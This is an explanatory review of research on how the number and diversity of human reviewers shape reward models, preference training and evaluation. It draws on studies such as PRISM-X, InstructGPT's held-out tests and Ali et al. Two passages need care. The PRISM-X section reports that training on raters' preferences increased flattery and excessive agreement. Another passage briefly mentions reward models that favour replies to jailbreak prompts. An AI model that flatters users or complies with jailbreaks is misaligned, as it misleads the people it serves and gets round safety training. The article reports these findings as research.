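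It helps the company to know that two labels came from the same person, even without knowing who, because it can then check how often one person's choices match. Two labels from one customer would agree 51% of the time in the first customer base and 66% in the second. The pseudonymous codes that the company needs to measure ρ would be enough. The paper uses such pairs to estimate how much scores vary between people, and adds a correction to DPO. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the model away from a compromise option and towards the options with the highest average score.

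An exact method needs much more. The paper supposes that one member of every user type labels every comparison, and that the types are equally common. Its training formula then keeps only the comparisons on which all types agree. The reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, one person's odds of picking reply A over reply B are e^(gap). If the types choose independently, their odds multiply:

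P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(sum of the gaps)

To get the average gap, take the logarithm of the ratio between how often all types pick a draft and how often they all reject it, then divide by the number of types. Suppose one type picks the plain draft 70% of the time and another, equally common, picks it 1% of the time. Both pick it in 0.7% of comparisons and both reject it in 29.7%. The log of 0.7/29.7 is −3.75, and half of that is −1.87, which is the average of the two types' separate gaps, 0.85 and −4.60.

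Split votes do not have this property. The paper proves that with more than three types, any training formula of this kind that finds the right answer must discard every comparison with disagreement. In the two-type example, discarding those comparisons wastes about 70% of the labels. If there were ten types, each equally likely to prefer either option, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous.

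The paper tested the method on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training. The simulation drew new choices for each comparison until all three types agreed, so it discarded no comparisons. Repeating this with real reviewers would be expensive. The paper also suggests a cheaper method, which is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the result to relabel the data. This uses all the labels, but the company must know each reviewer's type and pay to train and store several models.

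The average score also differs from an average of needs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns consistent choices into a large gap in scores, so a customer who always picks the draft without an exclamation mark appears to need it badly. The paper describes the choice of average as a social and policy question, and says a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

### More reviewers in the same pool

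Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, tested how the number of reviewers affects a single pooled model. They used comparisons that human annotators had made between clips of simulated robots running, walking and hopping. They kept the total number of comparisons the same but drew them from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators. Each set of comparisons trained a reward model, which in turn trained the robots.

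With a conventional single model, the robots performed markedly worse as the number of annotators rose. Results hardly changed with Yuan and colleagues' model, which has four scoring components, or experts, and weights them according to the clip. The two models performed about equally with ten annotators, but with 100 the conventional model averaged 77.4 and theirs averaged 84.3, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The conventional model is the same design with only one expert, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra experts fairly well.

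This is not a reason to keep the pool small. Ten people's labels are easier to fit than 100 people's because they contain fewer standards, not because they are more representative. Yuan and colleagues judged the robots by the benchmark's own measure of performance, so the experiment does not show whether either model suited the annotators or people outside the pool. There is no such independent measure of whether an email is courteous.

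The new model also only partly resolves disagreement. It still gives each clip one final score, so when two people want opposite things from the same clip, the score has to be a compromise, as with any other reward model. Its advantage probably comes from applying different criteria to different kinds of movement. The exact figures call for some caution, because the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which model performed best on one of the maze tasks.

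### Several reward models

Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set, or ensemble, that reproduces the split in opinion. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the share of its models that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it. For the kettle emails, four of five models could score the phone number higher, and the other could score the written instructions higher. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares, and prove that an ensemble can reduce this error to ε with a number of models proportional to 1/ε, however many people there are.

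Training adds one model at a time, each fitted to the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to capture. It requires several judges per comparison, but not reviewers' identities or predefined groups. The four datasets in the experiments averaged between 3.5 and 10 judgements per comparison, and in one of them language models supplied the judgements. Two to four reward models often had a smaller error than the best possible single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

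That benchmark is fairly easy to beat when opinion is divided. If a question splits people 60 to 40, a model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.16, however well the company trains it. The benchmark also excludes the probabilities that an ordinary reward model produces, which can also express a 60/40 split.

The company then trains a separate version of the agent with each reward model, so costs rise with the size of the ensemble. It must also decide which version answers which email. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several answers, letting users choose a version, or picking one at random in proportion to its weight. Random selection would send written instructions to 20% of the customers who cannot phone and 20% of those who would rather call. Although the ensemble preserves the minority's preference, the company still has to find out which customers hold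 it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method is an easier way to notice a problem. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each reply, and a wide range suggests that reviewers were applying different standards. When they trained it on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and for avoiding harm, it detected the conflict without information about which labels were which. Avoiding replies with a wide range also reduced the model's preference for replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Without reviewers' identities, though, a wide range is only a reason to investigate and doesn't measure how much reviewers differ.

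### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, models the preferences of separate groups and favours the group that a policy would serve worst. In the kettle example, the lowest score from either group is 0 for the phone number, 2 for the number with a form and 1 for the written instructions. The rule therefore selects the number with a form, which neither the Borda count nor the average ranked first.

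*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that comparisons can't support this calculation. Choices depend only on the gaps between a person's scores, so adding 5 to every score from the customers who cannot phone would leave their choices unchanged. Their scores would become 5, 10 and 15, and the lowest score for each reply would be 3, 2 and 1. The same rule would then choose the phone number, which these customers cannot use. Averaging avoids this problem because the extra 5 points raise all three averages equally.

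A company could avoid the ambiguity by choosing a common zero, for example by measuring each group's gain over the agent's current reply. That makes the rule usable, but choosing the zero is a decision about fairness that the company can't settle from the labels. It also needs to decide which groups count. Halpern and colleagues warn that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrow groups may not provide enough data to train a reliable model.

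### Keeping several acceptable answers

Some disagreements arise only because reviewers have to pick one winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. A reviewer might accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable, with no limit on how many they could accept. Three people judged three replies to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by a majority of judges. If a company kept only the most accepted reply to each prompt, it would keep the reply in position A for 57 prompts, B for 36 and C for 14. But a majority accepted the replies in those positions for 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively.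 Replies tied for most accepted on 44 prompts, so part of A's lead may come from how the study broke ties.

The 79% is weaker evidence of shared viewpoints than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If each decision had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-supported replies. The participants' written reasons are more informative, though anecdotal. For example, two of three judges accepted a reply that read a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, while all three accepted a more practical reply that would have replaced it. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so the study doesn't show whether preserving several answers would improve one.

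The support company could find a compromise that forced choices would miss by asking of each reply, "Would this do?" Customers who cannot phone would reject the bare phone number, but both groups might accept the number with a form. This takes more work because someone has to judge every reply separately, and the agent must still send just one. The company would also need to look at who rejects a reply, because the bare phone number would pass a simple majority test with 80% acceptance.

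### A model for each person

Personalisation avoids choosing one answer for everyone. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested it on 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's preferences. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as released. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The third added a short learned code for each person during training. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt, either demographic details alone or a fuller profile based partly on their past preferences.

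| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled feedback from a diverse group produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalisation added only about 1.5 points, and after full conversations the difference in how often people ranked each trained model first was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues infer that people share enough preferences for most to benefit from the same training. They also suggest that the pooled model may personalise indirectly, because people who raise the same topics often want similar answers.

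An average gain of 1.5 points could come mostly from a few people, for example if 80% of participants gained nothing and the other 20% gained about 7 points. The participants had also supplied some of the training data, so the results do not show how well either model suits a new user. The personalised model assigns new users a generic code until it has learned from their ratings. Prompts performed poorly, but this may not hold for stronger models, since the experiment used small open ones whose prompted versions also gave shorter replies.

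Both kinds of training increased flattery and excessive agreement by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and attempts to act as a social companion by about 0.6. Participants tended to give higher ratings to replies with these traits, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for reply length. If almost all reviewers like being flattered, neither a larger pool of reviewers nor a separate model for each person will remove the flattery.

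Kirk and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could replace the participants. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play each person using that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as the humans did, but it picked the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. When it read the participant's conversations instead, it picked the favourite 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings matched their top-ranked choice 69% of the time. A simulated panel can estimate which model people like on average, but it is poor at identifying the customers whom that model serves badly.

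## Experiments that change who gives the feedback

If a model fitted to a handful of people mainly learns what those people want, it should do worse with someone new. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some have trained a model on one set of people and tested it on held-out reviewers, whose labels were not used in training. Others have let different groups decide which model everyone gets, or how a model behaves, and then compared the results.

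### Writers the model had not met

An early test used people who write questions rather than people who review answers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets that crowdworkers had written to train and test language models. In OpenBookQA, each worker turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question and made up the wrong answers. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

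Dataset builders often hire a small group of good workers and have each write hundreds of examples, so a few people can supply most of a dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share from the top five writers | Effective number of writers (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 67 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 10 |

The last column gives the effective number of reviewers for each dataset, assuming that everyone outside the top five wrote equally often. This assumption gives the highest possible number, so CommonsenseQA's 132 writers count as ten or fewer.

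Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on each dataset. When the input also identified who had written each example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose slightly on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Knowing the writer should not help anyone answer a science question, so the gains suggest that BERT was using the writers' habits. For example, if one writer tends to make the correct answer the longest, a model given the writer's identity can often pick the correct answer without understanding the question.

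BERT could also identify the writer. In a second experiment, Geva and colleagues used it to attribute each example to one of the five most prolific writers or to "other". They measured its performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed examples and false attributions. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top CommonsenseQA writers, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 for the MNLI writers, none of whom wrote more than 10% of the examples.

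In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues removed all the work of certain writers from the training data, tested BERT on that work, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, they did this with five groups of five occasional writers, and accuracy fell by between 12 and 23 points each time. Accuracy changed by between −10 and +7 points on CommonsenseQA, where repeated runs varied widely, and by between −5 and +3 points on MNLI.

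The largest fall, 23 points, came from a group whose members wrote only 0.8% of OpenBookQA, or about 44 questions. A score on so few questions has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the exact size of the fall is unreliable. However, scores fell in all five cases, which is harder to attribute to chance.

But an unfamiliar writer's questions might simply be harder. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training data, in place of the same number of other examples. This should help a lot with the writer's remaining questions if the model had been missing the writer's habits, but hardly at all if the questions were just difficult. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers. On MNLI it barely changed, so the differences between MNLI's writers probably came from how hard their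 examples were.

This control also shows that a held-out score can hide a model's difficulty with new writers. When Geva and colleagues held out OpenBookQA's most prolific writer, BERT's accuracy was only about one point below the random split, but it rose sharply once BERT was trained on some of that writer's questions. The questions were probably easier than average, which had made up for BERT's unfamiliarity with them.

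Geva and colleagues ran the control only on the prolific writers, one at a time. The drops of 12 to 23 points came from groups of occasional writers, so harder questions may still explain some of that loss. The control also can't separate a writer's style from the subjects they tend to choose.

### Reviewers left out of a reward model

In 2022, OpenAI ran two held-out tests on InstructGPT, with much milder results. For the first, it hired a separate group of reviewers who supplied no training data. They ranked the models much as the training reviewers did, and strongly preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from. OpenAI concluded that InstructGPT had not simply overfitted to the people who trained it.

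In the second test, OpenAI divided its training reviewers into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. It repeated this until each group had been left out, using three random starting points each time. The reward models predicted the choices of reviewers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out reviewers 69.6%.

Reviewers disagree, which limits how well any single model can predict their choices. The reviewers who supplied OpenAI's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a reward model that had not been trained on a given reviewer's feedback predicted that person's choices almost as well as another reviewer's choices would have.

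Agreement of 72.6% between reviewers also limits how accurately a model can predict their choices, but the limit depends on how their disagreements are distributed. If reviewers are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would be right about 73% of the time, and the reward models' 69.6% would be close to the best possible. If every comparison instead divides reviewers 84 to 16, the same model would be right 84% of the time, and the reward models would have missed much of what reviewers agree on. The published figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

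### Why one gap was large and the other small

A question writer produces the text that the model later reads, so the model can learn their phrasing, favourite subjects and style of wrong answer. A reviewer who compares two replies adds only a choice, and the model can't tell from the replies who made that choice. A reward model therefore can't learn a separate rule for each reviewer the way BERT could for each writer. OpenAI also never split a customer's prompts between training and testing, so its models could not benefit from recognising a customer's style.

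A pooled reward model makes many of its mistakes on the people it was trained on. Suppose 60% of reviewers always prefer an apology and 40% always prefer the plain draft. A reward model that always favours the apology will be right 60% of the time on its training reviewers and, on average, 60% of the time on new ones. The average gap between the two accuracies is zero, even though 40% of reviewers never get the reply they want. A small gap therefore shows that the new reviewers resemble the old ones as a group, but the model may still be wrong for many people in both groups.

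The gap also depends on how evenly people contribute. The support company could run its own held-out test on whether replies should apologise. As before, the lead picks the plain draft 90% of the time and each colleague picks it 30%.

| Held-out reviewer | Labels in training | Draft the model favours | Accuracy on training reviewers | Accuracy on the held-out reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colleague | Lead 600, three colleagues 100 each | Plain | 70% | 30% |
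| One colleague | Lead 100, three colleagues 100 each | Apology | 55% | 70% |
| The lead | Four colleagues 100 each | Apology | 70% | 10% |

With the company's actual shares of feedback, accuracy falls by 40 points for a held-out colleague. If everyone had contributed equally, it would rise by 15 points, because the held-out colleague shares the majority's taste, while the lead's labels count as errors in the training score.

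OpenAI's pool of about 40 people was much larger. If its five groups were equal in size, each reward model was trained on feedback from around 32 people and tested on about eight new ones. The result is weak evidence about a model trained on feedback from four people, or from one person and a few occasional helpers. An average over eight people could also hide one whose preferences the model predicted very badly.

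OpenAI had made its training reviewers more alike by screening them, giving them detailed instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. The screening test measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful replies and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. Screening can't fully explain the small gap, because the separately hired reviewers skipped the test and still ranked the models similarly. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened reviewers did. The tasks may matter more, because many prompts asked for a summary, an answer to a question or a reply that followed an explicit instruction, and most people can tell whether a reply has the number of paragraphs requested.

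Both sets of reviewers came from the same two suppliers, Upwork and Scale AI. The tests show that InstructGPT's reward model can predict the preferences of similar contractors, but they don't show whether it can predict the public's.

Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 poll that illustrates the difference. It asked young people in Malaysia whether the country should keep special privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups, or treat all races and religions equally. Overall, 49% favored the privileges and 48% favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A model trained on Malay respondents would predict support for the privileges. It would be right for about 73% of both the people it trained on and held-out Malay respondents, so it would pass a held-out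 test with no gap between the two. In East Malaysia, it would be right for at most 35% of respondents.

A held-out test is therefore less informative when the two sets of people are more alike. For the support company, feedback from a sixth employee in the same office would be a weak test of whether customers like the agent's tone.

### When a sample chooses for everyone

The second kind of experiment changes who makes the decision and measures the effect on everyone else. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) ran one in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, using the dataset behind PRISM-X. In late 2023, people from around the world started conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it.

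Ideally, Kirk and colleagues would have trained a new model on each sample's feedback, but that was beyond the scope of the study. Instead, they let each sample choose its favourite from the 21 existing models and asked what would happen if everyone had to use it. They ran the main version with a US sample recruited to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity.

For each trial, Kirk and colleagues drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole US sample, or 100 people from a single group: men, white people, or people aged 45 and over. They selected the model those people rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited the whole US sample and, separately, people who were not men, people who were not white, and people under 45. They repeated the draws to get a range of outcomes for each kind of sample.

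They called the quality of an outcome its welfare and measured it in two ways:

mean rating of model i = average over people of (person's average score for i)

mean choice of model i = average over people of (share of the conversations offering i in which the person scored i highest)

Both averages leave out anyone who never saw the model. The first measure depends on people using the slider in similar ways. The second avoids this problem because it uses only which answer each person liked best.

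Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that people in general liked less. Kirk and colleagues describe the larger samples as appearing to have first-order stochastic dominance over the smaller ones. This means that for any level of welfare, t:

P(large sample's choice scores t or less) ≤ P(small sample's choice scores t or less)

So whatever standard the company sets, a larger sample is at least as likely as a smaller one to beat it. This is a stronger result than a higher average, which could also come from a few excellent choices and several terrible ones.

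One reason is that most participants rated only some of the models. In a related analysis of how stable the model rankings were, Kirk and colleagues counted the evidence each sample size provides.

| People sampled | People who rated each model | Comparisons between each pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 791 | 168 |
| 500 | 317 | 67 |
| 100 | 63 | 14 |
| 50 | 32 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 |

If individual ratings of a model have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average of six ratings has a standard error of about 10 points, and an average of 63 has one of about 3. Picking the highest of 21 such averages also favours any model that happened to be rated by people who like it. With ten people, almost any model could come near the top. Even with 100 people, support was spread fairly evenly across the ten leading models.

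Samples drawn from a single group tended to choose models that were worse for the people left out. The outcome for the US sample as a whole was worse when 100 men chose than when 100 people from the full sample did. A sample of 100 white people appeared to choose better than 100 representative people, as measured by the average rating of the whole US sample, but participants who were not white were worse off.

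An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of users are white. Model A scores 70 with white users and 60 with everyone else, for an average of 67. Model B scores 67 and 66, for an average of 66.7. In an all-white sample, the gap is three points, so A usually wins. In a representative sample, the gap is only 0.3, so the choice is almost random. Using the all-white sample therefore produces a slightly higher average score, about 67.0 against 66.9, but the score with other users is near 60 instead of about 63. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it requires nothing more unusual than a large majority with consistent tastes.

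A better average therefore doesn't prove that the support company chose its reviewers well. A panel of only the company's most common type of customer could improve overall satisfaction and still make the agent worse for the people it already serves badly.

No sample could have found a model that suited most people. The US sample's best model by the mean-choice measure reached only 45%, which means that when it appeared alongside up to three random rivals, people preferred one of the rivals more than half the time. It could only do worse against all 20 rivals at once. The model still had real advantages, since picking at random from four answers would give 25%. Lasting differences in taste don't explain all of the remaining 55%, because a model that someone usually likes can still sometimes give a poor answer.

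The topics people discussed also affect these results. Participants chose their own topics, so a group might favour a model because it handles that group's subjects well. Kirk and colleagues say that the experiment cannot separate this from a difference in taste. They found that Zephyr, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial subjects and much less well when participants could discuss anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. But even when people asked near-identical questions, they differed in which answers they preferred. One cluster of such questions, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants.

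The UK sample and a version that estimated the missing ratings gave similar results. Kirk and colleagues warn that their samples match the census on only a few traits and are too small to be representative on other traits, so some differences between groups may be due to chance.

All 21 models are now several generations old, so their rankings are only of historical interest. Larger samples probably still have an advantage, since it comes from differences between people, but the size of that advantage may have changed. If today's models are closer in quality, a small sample's mistakes would matter less. The participants only chose between finished models, so the experiment didn't measure how much training on a small group's feedback changes a model's behaviour.

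### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did train the models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five replies to prompts about gender. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. Participants rated each reply on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, defined as recognising and considering the user's emotions. Everyone gave the same number of ratings, so the experiment tests the influence of groups, and no individual could dominate as the lead does at the support company.

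Ali and colleagues found that the groups rated differently, using a regression that allowed for differences between individual participants and between the instructions behind the replies. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than white participants', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'. A change in odds can look larger than the change in the ratings themselves. If half of women called a reply toxic, odds 18% lower would mean that about 45% of men did.

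Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate versions of seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. They used the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Changing which group's toxicity ratings trained the model did not significantly change its emotional awareness, and changing which group's emotional awareness ratings trained it did not significantly change its toxicity.

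Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242. Switching from men's ratings to women's changed the result by about a seventh of that, so the composition of the pool had a measurable but modest effect on the models.

Black and conservative participants rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This is probably because more generous reviewers accept more of the weak replies, so training does less to steer the model away from them. The same would happen at the support company if its most easily satisfied employee gave most of the labels.

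This doesn't mean that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini scored the models by its own standard of emotional awareness, and no one from any of the groups judged the models trained on their ratings. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on their ratings to the one that GPT-4o-mini scored higher. To validate the scores, Ali and colleagues asked two human experts to assess 50 replies, and GPT-4o-mini's assessments matched theirs 85% of the time. That supports the scores in general, but it can't show whether different groups would have scored the models differently.

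People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups. Recruiting one woman and one man would therefore not have captured what women and men think.

The sample also underrepresented conservatives and older people, every prompt concerned gender, and both countries are wealthy and Western. The trained models were small and mostly lacked safety training, so a current commercial model might respond less, or differently, to the same ratings.

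### Keeping or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also kept the participants the same but changed how their disagreements were handled. About three people rated each reply, and at least two of them gave different ratings in 85% of cases. The experiment compared five ways of preparing the toxicity ratings for training.

| Ratings used in training | Labels per reply | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
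| Every rating | About 3 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | 1, for about one reply in seven | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that a majority vote discards. But keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels, and a larger training set often helps by itself.

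The average rating is a fairer comparison with the majority vote, because both give one label per reply. Using the average still reduced toxicity by 45% more than using the vote, and came close to the result of using every rating. This suggests that most of the advantage came from including all three people's views, and little from the extra labels.

The rating scale probably explains part of the vote's poor result. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. In those cases the "majority" was one person's opinion, which would explain why voting did barely better than using a single rater. Three raters can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so voting might lose less there.

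The unanimous ratings did worst, but they covered only about 260 of the 1,761 replies. The experiment can't separate the effect of excluding disagreement from the effect of having so little data.

The methods are also easy to rank by toxicity, since the aim was to reduce it, but not by apologies, since there was no aim to have more or fewer of them.

Another line of work gives less weight to reviewers who seem less reliable. *RE-PO* (2025) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 human annotators that records who gave each label. The method estimates each annotator's reliability, weights their labels accordingly, and updates the estimates during training. It rated most annotators as reliable and discounted the labels of a smaller number.

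The results improved on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare replies. The length-adjusted win rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and that of Mistral 7B rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. This is useful evidence that using annotators' identities can improve training. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether new people, or the discounted annotators, prefer the result, so it isn't a held-out test.

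Careless annotators and careful ones with unusual tastes can both look unreliable, because both often disagree with everyone else. Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice could help tell them apart. Someone who changes their choice may be careless or undecided, while someone who makes the same unpopular choice both times probably prefers it.

Methods for detecting individual mistakes have the same problem. In the robot experiments by Yuan and colleagues, one existing method tried to filter out corrupted labels, but its performance still fell markedly as the pool grew. They explain that the filter targets single bad labels, while the larger pool brought in people who consistently applied different standards.

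The support company would have a further problem with reliability weights. The lead gives 60% of the labels, and no two employees review the same email. A method that judges reviewers by how well they fit the overall pattern would probably treat her taste as the pattern and mark her four colleagues as unreliable.

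## How many reviewers should judge each item

The support company could have several employees judge the same email to find out where they disagree, but on a fixed budget, it would then review fewer emails. The table shows what the company could do with 1,000 labels.

| Labels per email | Emails covered | Standard error of each email's split | Chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of emails |
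|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 points | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 22 points | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 16 points | 37% |
| 40 | 25 | 8 points | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 points | 90% |

The third column gives the typical error in the estimated share of people who prefer an apology in reply to a single email, if opinion is evenly divided. In that case, five random people will split 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time, so five labels can easily make a contested reply look settled. A hundred labels per email would give a good estimate, but only for ten emails.

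### Following reviewers from item to item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from real datasets. They found that five to ten labels per item were too few for many common measures, and that a fixed budget could give more reproducible results with as many as 100 labels per item. But they treated the labels as if each came from a different person.

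Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used bootstrap sampling, which simulates many studies by drawing at random from a real one, with repeats allowed. One of their datasets was DICES, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The untracked version draws some conversations, then a new set of reviewers for each one. The tracked version draws one set of reviewers and uses their labels for every conversation.

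The difference matters because some reviewers are stricter than others. In the untracked version, a strict reviewer may judge one conversation and a lenient reviewer the next, so their leanings largely cancel out within each imaginary study. In the tracked version, a study that happens to get strict reviewers is strict throughout, as a real study would be, so results vary more between studies. The untracked version misses this variation and makes the results look more certain than they are.

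Each simulated study compared two artificial models. Model A's answers came from the human labels, so it matched people's judgements as well as any model could. Model B was the same except for random changes to some of its answers (30% in the main results). Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant difference between the models, and the number of labels per item that gave the strongest result at that budget.

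| Dataset and measure | Labels needed, untracked | Labels needed, tracked | Best labels per item, untracked | Best labels per item, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 100 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 9 | 20 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy here measures only whether a model's most common answer to an item matches the reviewers' most common answer. Mean absolute error compares the full distribution of answers, so it distinguishes a 60/40 split from a 90/10 split.

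In the toxicity data, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20. For this dataset, the tracked version draws a batch and then draws reviewers from the people who rated it. With one label per comment, 500 labels could come from 500 people in the untracked version but from only about 25 in the tracked version, which explains why the tracked version needs a larger budget. The fivefold increase for accuracy is approximate. The budgets tested jumped from 250 to 500 and from 1,000 to 2,500, so the true factor could be anywhere between two and ten.

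The evidence for DICES was weaker, although the number of labels needed looks unchanged. For accuracy, the p-value at 5,000 labels rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. When model B had changes to only 20% of its answers, mean absolute error needed 2,500 labels instead of 1,000. Accuracy needed 25,000 labels in the untracked version and never became significant in the tracked version, even with 50,000.

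### What ten conversations can show

A company that followed the DICES result for mean absolute error would collect 1,000 labels on ten conversations. Ten were enough in the simulation because model B's errors fell at random across all the conversations, so any ten contained plenty. Real faults are often confined to certain cases. If an agent makes mistakes only with customs charges, which come up in 5% of emails, a random sample of ten emails has a 60% chance of including none that mention them.

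The tracked DICES simulation also changes two things at once. The same reviewers judge every conversation, so going from 40 to 100 reviewers gives each conversation 60 more labels and also adds 60 people to the panel. Part of the benefit must come from the larger panel, which reduces the error due to reviewers' stable differences. The company could get that part by having the extra people judge different emails.

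The figure of 100 is also imprecise. It was the largest number tested, so the best number could be higher, and the next largest numbers tested were 80 and 60. Because the method can draw the same person more than once, 100 draws from 123 people include only about 69 different reviewers on average.

This problem is worse in the toxicity data, where each comment had only about five raters, so twenty labels per comment in the simulation just repeat a few people's opinions. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five reviewers, the results resembled those for toxicity. They suggest that the small number of reviewers may explain the pattern in both, which makes the toxicity result weak evidence that one label per comment is enough.

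All these figures concern an evaluation's power to tell two models apart. Pandita and colleagues did not train a model, so the best number of labels may be different for training a reward model.

### The case for one label per item

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) made the opposite recommendation for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked each translation's errors as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into scores. The study covered 181 documents, which 15 systems translated into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators rated each document, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

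Riley and colleagues drew many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether they ranked the systems consistently. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is how often every significant difference in one study points the same way in a second study of the same design. If the first study finds A better than B and C better than D, the second must rank both pairs the same way.

They then compared two ways of allocating n ratings, either one for each of n documents or two for each of n/2. One rating per document gave consistently more stable results. Differences between documents caused more noise than differences between translators, so rating a new document helped more than rating the same one again.

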